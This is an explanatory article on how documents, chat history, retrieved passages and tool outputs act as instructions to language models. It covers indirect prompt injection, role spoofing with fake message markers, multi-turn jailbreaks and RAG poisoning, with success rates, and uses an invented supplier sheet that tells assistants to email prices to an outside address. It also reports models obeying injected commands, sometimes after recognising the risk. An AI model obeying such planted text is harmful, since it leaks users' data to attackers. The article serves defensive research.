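# Long context as an attack surface: how documents, chat history and tool outputs come to act as instructions

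## What is in a context window and who writes it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and the "agents" that sort a mailbox or book a trip all combine such a model with ordinary software that decides what text the model gets. That text is the context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it as the set of tokens included when the model generates output. The context window is all the text that a model can read when it produces its next output. The context is part of a system's "attack surface", the places where an outsider can act on the system, because a sentence anywhere in it can change what the model does next, and many people may have written those sentences.

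The attack surface has also become very large. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's newer models, enough for several long novels.

### How text gets into the window

Tokens are word pieces. A common English word is usually one token, and a rare one splits into several. According to Anthropic, the window includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the user normally doesn't see), every message, tool results, images, documents, tool definitions and the output the model is writing.

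All of this reaches the model as one sequence. To keep the parts distinguishable, the software around the model inserts role tags, which label a stretch of text as system, developer, user, assistant or tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), its published rules for model behavior, states that the application sets the role, not the model. A tag therefore records the route by which the text came in, not who wrote it. According to the same document, the user role carries what the end user types and also serves as "a catch-all" for any other data that the model should have. If a developer puts a supplier's contract into a user message, the contract gets the user label even though the supplier's lawyers wrote it. This matters because the tags feed the instruction hierarchy, the rule that system, developer, user and tool text take priority in that order when they conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to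 the Model Spec* calls its version the Chain of Command.

Retrieval is the most common way for a stranger's text to enter the context window. The application searches the web or a company's files for passages relevant to the user's request, then adds them to the context before the model answers.

An agent does more than answer. It works in a loop, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, write out formally. The history $H_t$ is a list of messages, each with a role and some content. At each step the model produces either text for the user or a tool call, meaning a request to run a search, open a file or send an email. The software runs the tool, gets back a result $o$, and attaches it to the end of the history:

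$$H_{t+1} = H_t \cdot (\text{tool}, o)$$

The model then reads the whole of $H_{t+1}$ and chooses the next step. The basic loop does not check $o$ before adding it. $o$ also stays in the context, so if the model makes ten calls, the first result is still there during the other nine and when the model writes its final answer.

Memory carries text from one session to the next. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the model keeps a file of notes about commands it has learned and mistakes to avoid. The software loads the beginning of that file into each new session. When a session outgrows its context window, the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, usually written by a model. This is called compaction.

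### A request, counted in tokens

In this invented example, a company's purchasing department uses an AI assistant that can search the company's files and read and send email. An employee has worked with it all morning. In her last message, which is 60 tokens long, she asks the assistant to finish the supplier comparison and email it to everyone on the project list.

| Part of the context | Tokens | Share | Who could have written it |
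|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2,000 | 3.4% | The developer of the assistant |
| Tool descriptions | 1,500 | 2.5% | The developer, or an outside firm that supplies a tool |
| Earlier turns | 12,000 | 20.1% | The user, the model, and the authors of anything the user pasted in |
| Retrieved documents | 24,000 | 40.3% | Colleagues, suppliers, anyone who can put a file or web page where the search will find it |
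| Tool outputs | 20,000 | 33.6% | The tool's operator, and whoever wrote the emails or pages that the tool fetched |
| Final user turn | 60 | 0.1% | The user, or the author of text that she copied |

The model reads 59,560 tokens, about 45,000 English words, and the message the user thinks of as her request is a thousandth of that. The request has far more influence than its length suggests because it sets the task, but anyone who inspects only the request misses 99.9% of the text. Retrieved documents and tool outputs make up 44,000 tokens, nearly three quarters of the total, and may contain nothing written by the user or the developer.

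These proportions are plausible. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a demonstration session in Claude Code with illustrative token counts. Before the user types anything, the window already holds about 7,850 tokens, which include the system prompt, notes from earlier sessions, project instructions and lists of available tools. The user then asks for a bug fix in 45 tokens. By the time she adds a 40-token follow-up, the window holds about 19,700 tokens, so even in this short session the follow-up is only about 0.2% of the text. She also sees little of what the model reads. When it reads a 2,400-token file, her screen shows only a one-line notice that it did so, and the system prompt and notes do not appear at all.

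The instruction surface is every part of the context whose wording can direct the model's behaviour, whether or not its author has the authority to direct it. In the purchasing example, that is potentially all 59,560 tokens.

### Why a check of the last message is not enough

Many safety tests, and many of the filters that companies run in front of their models, check whether a single message is harmful. This cannot work in general for a system like the purchasing assistant, because the model's output also depends on what came before that message. Let $u$ be the last message and $h$ everything before it. The model draws its output $y$ from $P(y \mid h, u)$, but a check of the last message computes its verdict $g(u)$ from $u$ alone. Suppose the model behaves safely when $u$ follows one history, $h_1$, and unsafely when it follows another, $h_2$. The verdict $g(u)$ is the same in both cases,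 so it must be wrong in one of them. A better classifier does not help if its input is still only $u$.

In the purchasing example, suppose the project list in the company's files names five colleagues, and the assistant emails them the comparison as intended. In a second version, one supplier has added a line to its product sheet asking AI assistants to copy in an outside address. If the model obeys, the company's price comparison goes to a bidder. The user typed the same 60 tokens in both versions, and a moderator who read only those tokens would have seen a routine office task.

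The argument depends on models behaving differently after different histories. Salmani and Lewis (2026) provide some evidence that they do in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They tested three models with freely downloadable weights, from OpenAI, Meta and Google, on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing after refusals, and a separate classifier, Llama Guard, labelled every message safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and the request, 85 to 100% of first replies were labelled safe, compared with 15 to 44% of 51st replies.

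The simulated user's messages grew milder as the conversation went on. After the first 30 or 40 messages, the classifier rated around half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the rest of the conversation, but the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If each reply had depended only on the message just before it, the replies should have recovered. Salmani and Lewis attribute the decline to the conversation history, since old requests, partial concessions and unsafe replies all stay in the context.

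The paper's caution is justified, because a message that Llama Guard labels safe may still pursue the harmful goal by alluding to something said earlier. This possibility weakens the claim that the pressure had eased, and it also shows how checking only the last message can fail. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the figures for later turns partly measure a model continuing what it had already begun. The study used only two requests, one classifier and no human reviewers, so its percentages should not be applied to other systems. The finding that the model's behavior depends on the conversation history is still useful.

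Work on agents supports this. The benchmark *BLINDSPOT* (2026) uses the term "trajectory dependence" to mean that judging the current action may require evidence from earlier in the interaction. *AgentCanary* (2026) includes 77 tasks in which an attack unfolds over several sessions through operations that each look harmless. Most of the agents did badly on these tasks, and only poisoned skill files (instruction files that add an ability to an agent) were harder to withstand.

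Some detectors check only single messages, partly because this takes less computation. In the standard design of a language model, every token interacts with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the length. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, calculate that 24 turns of 256 tokens, or 6,144 tokens in total, require almost 38 million pairwise interactions in each layer of the network. A single turn needs about 65,500. Their own detector avoids most of this computation by encoding each turn separately and then comparing the turns. It judges the conversation as a whole, which is an advance on checking only the last message, but it does not check the whole context. It keeps only the latest 24 turns and cuts each to 256 tokens, which would cover at most a tenth of the purchasing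 example. Its formal model of a conversation also includes only user and assistant turns, though Hu and colleagues grant that in practice the "conversation" may include tool outputs and retrieved passages.

Message filters are still useful because they can stop a blunt request for something dangerous, which is visible in the message itself. The argument here is about messages that are harmless on their own.

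### Who attacks whom

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that if a developer asked GPT-3 to translate a text, and the text contained an instruction to do something else, the model followed that instruction. The next day Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, proposed the name "prompt injection" (the phrase had appeared on Twitter that May). In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) traced the fault to the way developers build prompts, by joining their own instructions and other people's text into one string. The same practice makes SQL injection possible. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a username, and the program pastes it into its own query. Developers can prevent this by passing the command and the value to the database separately. Willison wanted language models to have a similar separation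 between instructions and data, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

In those first examples, the person typing was the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described attacks by a third party, who places instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else. They called this indirect prompt injection. They argued that once an application retrieves text by itself, processing that text is akin to running a stranger's code. An attacker can put the instructions on a public web page and wait for a search to retrieve them, plant them in a code repository, or email them to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. The instructions need not be visible to a human reader. In their tests, the chatbot in Microsoft's browser sidebar picked up instructions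 that the page did not display.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they built with GPT-4. The attacks could steal the user's data, slant summaries, or send messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. Often the attacker could state a goal and leave the method to the model. The evidence was qualitative, so it showed that the attacks were possible but gave little indication of how often they would work. Current models resist the plainer forms much better. Zhao and colleagues tested five of them in 2026, without added defences, and each withstood at least 92% of the benchmark attacks that arrived through web pages and local content. The models withstood an average of 57% of attacks when the instructions were in skill files.

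In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user attacks the model, trying to make it break its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to obey users and developers except in certain categories that call for a refusal or a deliberately limited answer, and the jailbreaker tries to get around those exceptions. They control the user turns and can adapt each one to the model's last reply. An attacker using indirect injection is usually in a much weaker position. In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues, the attacker controls what a tool returns but cannot see the system prompt or the earlier conversation.

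This attacker has one large advantage, though, which is that his request may be ordinary. Forwarding a file or paying an invoice is the assistant's job, and becomes harmful only because the wrong person requested it, so a filter for dangerous subjects won't catch it. Provenance, the record of who wrote a piece of text and by which channel it arrived, would settle whether the request is legitimate, but role tags record only the channel. The two threats can also overlap in a single message. Greshake and colleagues describe a user who copies text from a website and pastes it into the chat, unaware that the site has slipped an instruction into it. The message is correctly tagged "user" even though it contains an attacker's words.

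Sometimes there is no attacker. Soon after its launch in 2023, Bing Chat produced hostile and unsettling replies without any adversarial prompting, and Microsoft came under pressure to limit users' conversations with it. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes a milder case. Staff reviewing records of their own Claude Code use found single requests that contained contradictory instructions from the system prompt, the skill files and the user, such as to leave suitable documentation and to add no comments. The model generally worked out what the user wanted, but it had to reconcile the instructions first. These conflicts concerned only coding style, but an outdated safety rule or a careless permission in a forgotten project file enters the context the same way, without anyone intending harm. Length itself may also do harm, because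 Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, and the model has to recall the safety rules at the top of its system prompt.

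## How a model decides which text to obey

The companies that train language models have a rule for text without authority, such as the product sheet that asks AI assistants to copy in an outside address. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with operating systems. An operating system gives its core, the kernel, access to everything on the machine, and gives a downloaded program much less. Language models treated every instruction as if it ran in the kernel, so a stranger's instruction had as much authority as the developer's. The paper proposes ranking the sources of instructions and training models to defer to the higher-ranked source when two instructions conflict.

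The original ranking of instruction sources had three levels: the system message from the company that provides the model, then the user, then tool results. OpenAI has since put the developer between system and user, so the order is now system, developer, user, tool.

### The rule, step by step

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper on training models to follow this hierarchy, write the rule as a procedure. Start with $R_0$, which contains every response the model could give. Number the roles from the top, and let $S_i$ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$. Then, for each role in turn,

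$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i, \quad \text{or } R_i = R_{i-1} \text{ if the two sets have nothing in common}$$

Each role narrows the set that the roles above it have left. If a role's instructions would leave nothing, the procedure skips them.

Suppose the purchasing assistant has only four possible responses:

- $a$: email the comparison to the five colleagues on the project list
- $b$: email it to the five colleagues and the outside address
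- $c$: email it to the outside address alone
- $d$: send nothing

The system and developer prompts do not mention recipients, so all four responses remain after the first two steps. The user asks the assistant to email the five colleagues and nobody else, which leaves $\{a\}$. The product sheet, which a search tool returned, contains an instruction to send a copy outside, and its set is $\{b, c\}$. Since $\{a\} \cap \{b, c\}$ is empty, the procedure skips the product sheet and the assistant does $a$.

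The employee in the original example asked the assistant to email everyone on the list but never said "nobody else", so on a literal reading both $a$ and $b$ satisfy her request. The intersection is then $\{a, b\} \cap \{b, c\} = \{b\}$, which is not empty, so the procedure adopts the product sheet's instruction and sends the prices to a bidder. As written, the formula is weak because it accepts any lower instruction compatible with the higher ones, and an attacker can often meet that condition by adding a task instead of contradicting anyone. To get the right answer, the model must either read the user's request as excluding recipients she did not name or give tool text no power to set constraints. OpenAI's policy takes the second approach. According to *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the company's Model Spec gives tool outputs no instruction privilege by default.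 Anthropic publishes a related hierarchy for Claude but says explicitly that it is not strict.

Two instructions can also come from the same level. In a prompt for a monitoring model, Guo and colleagues wrote that the later instruction then replaces the earlier one. Models often do the reverse. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) collected almost 1.9 million scored replies from 14 models with freely downloadable weights. When two lines in a system message conflicted, only 11 to 36% of the replies that followed one of them followed the second. In tests with two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of them contained wording that flagged or hedged the conflict, so a user would seldom learn that there had been one.

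### How a model could tell the roles apart

To apply the hierarchy, a model has to know which role each stretch of text belongs to. Models can get this wrong, even though it should be easy. The software marks the start of each message with a special token, a reserved symbol that ordinary text cannot contain, followed by the name of the role. If a web page includes the same characters, the software converts them into several ordinary tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model need only look back to the most recent special token and read the word after it. A transformer, the standard type of network for language models, can do this with two layers. Commercial models have dozens, so lack of capacity cannot explain their mistakes.

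However, training gives models little reason to learn to identify roles by their special tokens. In ordinary training data, short requests come from users and blocks of structured data come from tools, so a model that guesses the role from the wording will nearly always be right, as will a model that reads the special tokens. The two methods give different answers only when somebody, such as an attacker, sends text that sounds like one role through the channel of another.

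In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined models' internal states to find out which method the models use. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text from those numbers. Training a probe for roles on real conversations would be useless here, because the user's text has user tags and also sounds like a user, so the probe might learn to detect either one.

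So they held the words constant. For each model they took 250 passages of ordinary web text, up to 1,024 tokens long, and wrapped each passage in the tags of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, the assistant's reply, and tool output. Only the tags differed, so only the effect of the tags could help the probe. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_t$, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness":

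$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

They then took real user messages from 200 conversations and measured them twice on each of four open models, once inside user tags and once inside tool tags. With the correct tags, average Userness was between 84 and nearly 100%. Inside tool tags it dropped only to between 76 and 88%, when it should have dropped to about zero if tags alone determined the role. The probability for the tool role never reached 20%. The researchers found a similar result for reasoning when they looked more closely at gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the right tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when they put the whole conversation inside user tags.

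The result is striking because the probe was trained only on tags, yet it responded to style. The natural explanation is that the model represents "has a user tag" and "sounds like a user" in much the same way. This does not establish the stronger conclusion of Ye and colleagues, that the model's internal representation has no boundary between roles. A probe of this kind reads one pattern in the hidden state, and the tag could leave a trace in another pattern that the model uses later. The reading also depends on how the probe is built. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on mock conversations of several messages, filled with random tokens, and found them much more reliable at detecting when a model had treated injected text as the user's. The figure of 76 to 88% is good evidence that style heavily influences these four models, but it does not reliably measure the size of that influence.

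### From confusion to obedience

To test whether a misleading internal reading affects what a model does, Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on an agent built on gpt-oss-20b. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a file of secrets. The researchers varied only the text around the command, using 212 templates. Some included a plain statement of who had supposedly written the command, others imitated the message formatting of various models, and others gave no hint of a source.

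The researchers measured the Userness of the command without the surrounding text and sorted the attempts by that measure. The agent sent the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest band of Userness and 70% in the highest, and success rose almost steadily in between. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Saying that the user wrote a command seems to be enough to move it towards the "user" region of the model's internal state.

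Userness still predicted an attack's success in a regression that controlled for the role each template declared. The coefficient was 6.01 on the log-odds scale, so ten extra points of Userness went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high. This makes it less likely that the high-Userness templates are just better attacks and their Userness is incidental. It doesn't rule out other explanations, since a template could change both the internal reading and the model's compliance through some third route. More direct evidence of cause comes from an attack in which the researchers planted imitation reasoning that models treated as their own. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10% when the researchers kept the argument but changed its style.

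The agent experiment used one model. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to two others, from the Qwen and Gemma families, and measured resemblance to system text instead of user text. They used 2,000 injected texts per model and 1,000 harmless ones for comparison. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The role probe scored 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for attacks that succeeded, and 0.63 and 0.76 for attacks that failed. The higher scores for successful attacks fit the theory, though the gap on Gemma is small.

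A rival method, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, did better, scoring 0.95 and 0.89 on successful attacks. Attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. The result is unsurprising because attention is closer to the production of the answer than role is, but it suggests that role confusion is only part of the process.

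A model can fail to defend against an injection even when it does not seem confused. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had met an injection and a probe had detected a trace of it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk and still took an action that did not defend against it. A model that states that an instruction is dangerous and then carries on has a problem with obedience, however it perceives the instruction's source.

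### Where text stands in the context

The model appears to identify system text by its position, much as it identifies the other roles by style. Ye and colleagues stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at the hundredth token. Untagged text at the very beginning registered as almost entirely "system". The reading then fell steadily with distance, and the real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Even when the system prompt was in its proper place at the start, the reading fell quickly from one token to the next. If this finding carried over to the purchasing assistant, whose system prompt is 2,000 tokens long, most of the developer's rules would hardly register as system text, even before the effects of a long conversation. But the researchers tested only gpt-oss-20b in this experiment,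 and they note that training on system prompts varies considerably between models.

Competing sources of instructions usually differ in several ways at once. A system prompt, for example, comes first, has the system role, and reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues separated these factors by keeping each instruction's wording fixed and changing only its delivery. When they put two conflicting lines in the same message, the first took precedence 72 to 95% of the time. When they put the lines in separate messages, that fell to between 23 and 63%, so the message boundary alone could change which instruction took precedence.

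Their results on the system role fit the intended hierarchy even less well. In every Qwen model, an operator's policy at the start of the system message lost most of its conflicts with a later line. In the two gpt-oss models it won most of them, at least when the model acted. The researchers also sent the same policy as a user message with a text label saying it was the operator's. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or where to write a file, the labelled user message beat the real system message (for gpt-oss, the developer message) in all 14 models, by 6 to 49 percentage points, which should never happen under the intended rule.

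Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, give a reason not to dismiss role tags entirely. They tested 41 harmless conflicts between system and user instructions, such as a request for structured data against a request for plain prose. Eight models could follow either instruction on its own at least 94% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, they followed the system instruction between 10 and 96% of the time. To measure the effect of the system channel, the researchers then put both instructions in the user message. On gpt-oss-20b, using the system channel made the model follow the system instruction 20 percentage points more often, so the channel does affect the behaviour of the model on which Ye and colleagues did most of their detailed probing. The gain is unlikely to come from splitting the instructions across two messages, because Laddha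 and colleagues found that splitting usually weakens the first instruction.

For two Llama models, the system channel led to drops of 26 and 29 points, and the split may well be part of the explanation there. The smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the system in only 10% of conflicts. Yet a probe of its internal state before it wrote anything predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prediction based on the type and style of the conflict. When the researchers shifted the internal state in a suitable direction, compliance with the system rose from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. Other directions that separated the two outcomes even more cleanly had almost no effect. A probe can therefore be accurate without identifying what controls behaviour, and this caution applies to role probes too. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), which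 probed four open models on identical instructions marked with different sources, states that none of its internal evidence identifies a mechanism.

### Training a model to follow the hierarchy

If models pick up the wrong cues because ordinary training data doesn't penalize them for it, one remedy is to train them on data that does. *IH-Challenge* does this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each task has a simple rule at a high level of the hierarchy, such as never to reveal a PIN or always to include a certain word. A message at a lower level tries to get the model to break the rule, and a short computer program checks whether the model did. The tasks are deliberately easy, so that a failure should mean the model followed the wrong instruction rather than that the work was too hard.

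A second model, without safety training, writes the lower-level messages. It tests each draft on the current version of the model in training and revises it based on the score, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. The model in training could score well by refusing anything that mentions a password, so the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusal as failure. In a run without these requests, the average score on tests of unnecessary refusal was 0.83 instead of 0.95.

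The researchers applied this to GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. They then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models, with a bounty for success, and let them revise their attacks as they went. Robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2% after training, even though the testers made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%.

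The model also improved on attacks it was not trained on, including fake system messages and attacks from a separately trained model. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, which used a fixed set of attacks, its score rose from 44% to 100%. It did not improve on conflicts between system and developer instructions. Its ability in science and mathematics stayed about the same, but its chat quality fell slightly. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, dropped from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences dropped from 0.46 to 0.40.

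These results are good, but they have the usual limits of a company testing its own model. The human testers attacked the same type of tasks the model was trained on. When the researchers froze the trained model and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

### Do models learn sources or attacks?

According to Ye and colleagues, a model resists an injection either by perceiving that the text came from a tool or by recognising the attack from training. They conclude that present defences rely on the second, which would make a high score on known attacks weak evidence that a model can resist new ones. They cite people who break models with nearly perfect benchmark scores once they can adapt their attacks. If they are right, developers will have to keep patching one attack after another.

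The results for GPT-5-Mini suggest that it did more than memorise attacks, since it improved so much on new ones and against people who revised their attacks dozens of times. But they don't show that the model learned to recognise sources. It might have learned to distrust any text that conflicts with an earlier rule, which would help against many new attacks but leave it vulnerable to one that sounds enough like the user. It is also unclear whether other defences that rely on further training, such as SecAlign, teach models to recognise sources.

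Edelman and colleagues tested this more directly. They distinguish two false cues, content (wording that sounds like a user) and structure (ordinary text that imitates the markers between messages). Both misled Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers then trained one copy of the model against misleading content and another against fake markers, holding back some examples of each. Each copy performed excellently on new attacks of the type it was trained on. The copy trained on fake markers did not improve against misleading content. The copy trained on misleading content improved on a few kinds of fake marker, reaching 36% accuracy, but not on imitations of Qwen's own format.

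In a model with only two layers, the researchers could observe attention directly. At first the model inferred a message's role from nearby content. After training against misleading content, it attended to role markers instead, but it did not distinguish real markers from fake ones, and an attack with fake markers that had failed before the training now worked. The model had switched from one unreliable cue to another, rather than memorizing a list of attacks or learning to identify the true source. Ye and colleagues do not include this third possibility in the choice they offer, but it fits the evidence best. Training can produce resistance that extends to new wording but not to other kinds of deception.

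Style is not the dominant influence in every model. When asked which role had sent a snippet, Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever misled by content but failed on fake markers. GPT-5.4 was misled by content more often. Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the largest commercial systems may not have the same internal weaknesses in the same proportions.

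The commercial systems' behaviour shows the same problem, though. Edelman and colleagues combined both cues in text that an agent received from a tool. They measured how often the agent carried out a harmful instruction from that text and, because a model may refuse some requests from anybody, how often it carried out the same instruction from the user. Claude Opus 5 complied 28.6% of the time for the user and 29.7% for the tool text. GPT-5.4 complied 49.8% and 47.8% of the time, respectively. The older Claude Opus 4.8 did better, at 34.8% for the user and 22.0% for the tool text. In a simpler test, where the attacker wanted only an ordinary office task done, the attack worked more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

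The researchers let the attacker insert any characters into the tool output. A careful tool would remove or alter suspicious ones, so real systems may fare better. Even so, the results differ greatly from those for the 2026 web-page attacks that current models withstood at least 92% of the time. The tests differ in other ways too, but a model's resistance to obvious attacks is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to text that passes for the user's.

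An outside group could help settle the dispute by training an open model on OpenAI's publicly released IH-Challenge dataset and comparing the results of the role probes and the two kinds of deception before and after. If the model had learned to track where text comes from, the probes should identify text inside tool tags as tool text however it sounded, and fake markers should stop working without any training on them.

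### When the user lends authority to a file

Even a model that could always tell where a piece of text came from could not simply ignore every instruction in a document or tool output, because users often ask assistants to follow instructions that someone else wrote. A user might ask an assistant to set up a program as the manual describes, fill in a form according to some notes, or answer the points in an email. In each case, the user gives the file some of their own authority, known as delegated authority.

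In the purchasing example, the employee might ask for a comparison that follows the company's purchasing guide, which says to convert all prices to euros and put delivery times in the last column. The guide is a retrieved document, so it is at the bottom of the hierarchy, but a model that ignored all instructions in documents would produce the wrong table. Because the employee asked for a comparison that follows the guide, the guide's formatting rules become part of the user's set, $S_{\text{user}}$.

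Suppose a user tells a model to follow a guide when formatting a table that compares prices, and somebody has added a line to the guide telling AI assistants to send each finished comparison to an outside address. The line is in the file she said to follow, but she asked only for help with the table's format, and a reasonable colleague would see that this does not cover sending prices out of the company. Role tags and provenance don't show how far she meant to rely on the guide, so the model has to judge that from the purpose of her request. A cautious system would ask her before doing something the request did not clearly include.

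Often the user has not mentioned the instructions. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark for defences against injection, observes that most instructions in third-party text are harmless and help to complete the task, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. Earlier test environments rarely contained such instructions, so a defence could look secure in them by holding the agent to the plan it made from the user's first message. In practice, the same defence could stop the agent from completing a task when a web page legitimately required another step, such as logging in.

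Unreliable recognition of sources is also a problem for defences that rely on suspicion. Ye and colleagues note that a model trained to distrust every request to upload a file will also distrust the user's own requests, so the model's judgement of what looks dangerous, rather than the user, decides which requests are carried out. Recognising sources reliably would at least limit the suspicion to text the user did not write.

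The software around a model can give text authority that no person intended it to have. He et al. found that when one coding agent passes a job to another, the software can present instructions from a file as a user message. The second agent can then follow an attacker's instructions even though it applies the instruction hierarchy correctly.

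## Instructions that arrive in retrieved documents

The supplier's product sheet can influence the purchasing assistant only if the search software retrieves it from the company's files. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is the term for answering from retrieved documents. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of planted documents, points out that an attacker who can get a document into the searched collection needs no access to the model, its system prompt or the search software.

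### From a supplier's file to the context

Suppose the supplier uploads a ten-page PDF to a folder that the company shares with its bidders. The software first collects the file, along with everything else the company indexes. Outsiders can contribute to many such collections. *DenialRAG* lists Wikipedia edits, web pages and manipulated search rankings as routes into public collections, and company wikis, shared documentation and imported material as routes into private ones. A wiki records who wrote each sentence, but software that copies only the current page does not copy that history.

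Next, the software extracts plain text from the file. The supplier controls everything in the file, including text that readers can't see on the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) explain in *CrackedPDFs* that extraction can discard the text's coordinates, its font, the way the page displays it and any annotations. Invisible lines then look the same as visible ones in the extracted text.

The software splits the text into chunks and indexes each one separately. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that chunks of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, worked well in their tests. The supplier doesn't know where the cuts will fall, and a cut through a planted passage can weaken it. But splitting also helps him, because it separates the passage from the rest of the document. A chunk from page seven may not include the supplier's name or the notice on page one that the file is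 advertising.

For each chunk, the index stores word counts, an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the chunk's meaning), or both. The supplier influences these through his choice of words. Neither contains any information about whether he is reliable. When the employee asks a question $q$, the software scores every chunk $d$ by how similar its embedding is to that of the question:

$$S(q, d) = \text{sim}\big(f(q), g(d)\big)$$

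Here $f$ and $g$ are the programs that compute the embeddings. The software keeps the $k$ chunks with the highest scores, where $k$ is often three to five. A supplier who can guess what buyers will ask can write a passage that closely resembles the question.

Finally, the software pastes the chunks into the context. The template in *Confundo* lists numbered passages without their author, date or address, followed by the question. The role tag records at most that the text came from a tool. A developer might want the assistant to trust the company's own price list over a bidder's brochure, but the model can't apply that rule unless the software has kept the source's name through every earlier step.

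### One document in a million

Suppose an attacker plants one chunk in an index of a million, and the retriever gives the model the five chunks that score highest for each question. The planted chunk enters the context whenever fewer than five others score higher, and it then makes up a fifth of the passages the model reads. If the five chunks were drawn at random instead, the planted one would be included once in 200,000 draws on average.

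In general, $m$ planted chunks make up $m/N$ of an index of $N$ chunks. If they all rank in the top $k$, they make up $m/k$ of the retrieved passages, which is $N/k$ times their share of the index. In this example, $N/k$ is 200,000. If the collection were ten times larger, the planted chunk would be ten times rarer, but it would still be retrieved unless the new material included better matches for the question.

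Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *PoisonedRAG*. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers, picked a wrong answer for each, and planted five passages supporting each wrong answer in a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. In the main version of the attack, the attacker could not see the collection or send queries to the retriever or the model. Across the 100 questions, the planted passages filled 96% of the five places in the context, and PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, gave the chosen wrong answer 97% of the time. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time on a Wikipedia collection nearly eight times as large.

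Allowing the attacker five planted passages for five places is generous, so the researchers also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer to questions from three standard datasets.

| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
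| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage was a fifth of the retrieved material but determined the answer about half the time, probably because the other four passages often contain little relevant evidence. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the top five passages for 50 questions with no attack, and for most questions fewer than three were relevant. If only one genuine passage answers the question, a planted one makes up half of the relevant evidence.

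Zhang and colleagues also argue that *PoisonedRAG* works only when the planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. The table suggests that this claim is too strong, although the attack clearly does better with a majority. They report that their own attack, which uses one planted passage per question, beats four earlier methods and gets past four defences. The attacker must know the correct answer, which is rarely difficult for a public fact.

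Other work suggests that early tests overstated how often these attacks would succeed against real systems. Hu, Jiang and colleagues note that earlier tests often used documents so short that the software never had to split them. With 128-token chunks and one planted passage per question, the best of the earlier attacks succeeded 54% of the time on the study's main dataset. When users reworded the question, the earlier attacks lost a further 40 to 50% of their effect. Zou and colleagues had found a much smaller drop from rewording, from 97% to 87%, probably because they planted five passages, so the attack could still work if one or two dropped out of the ranking.

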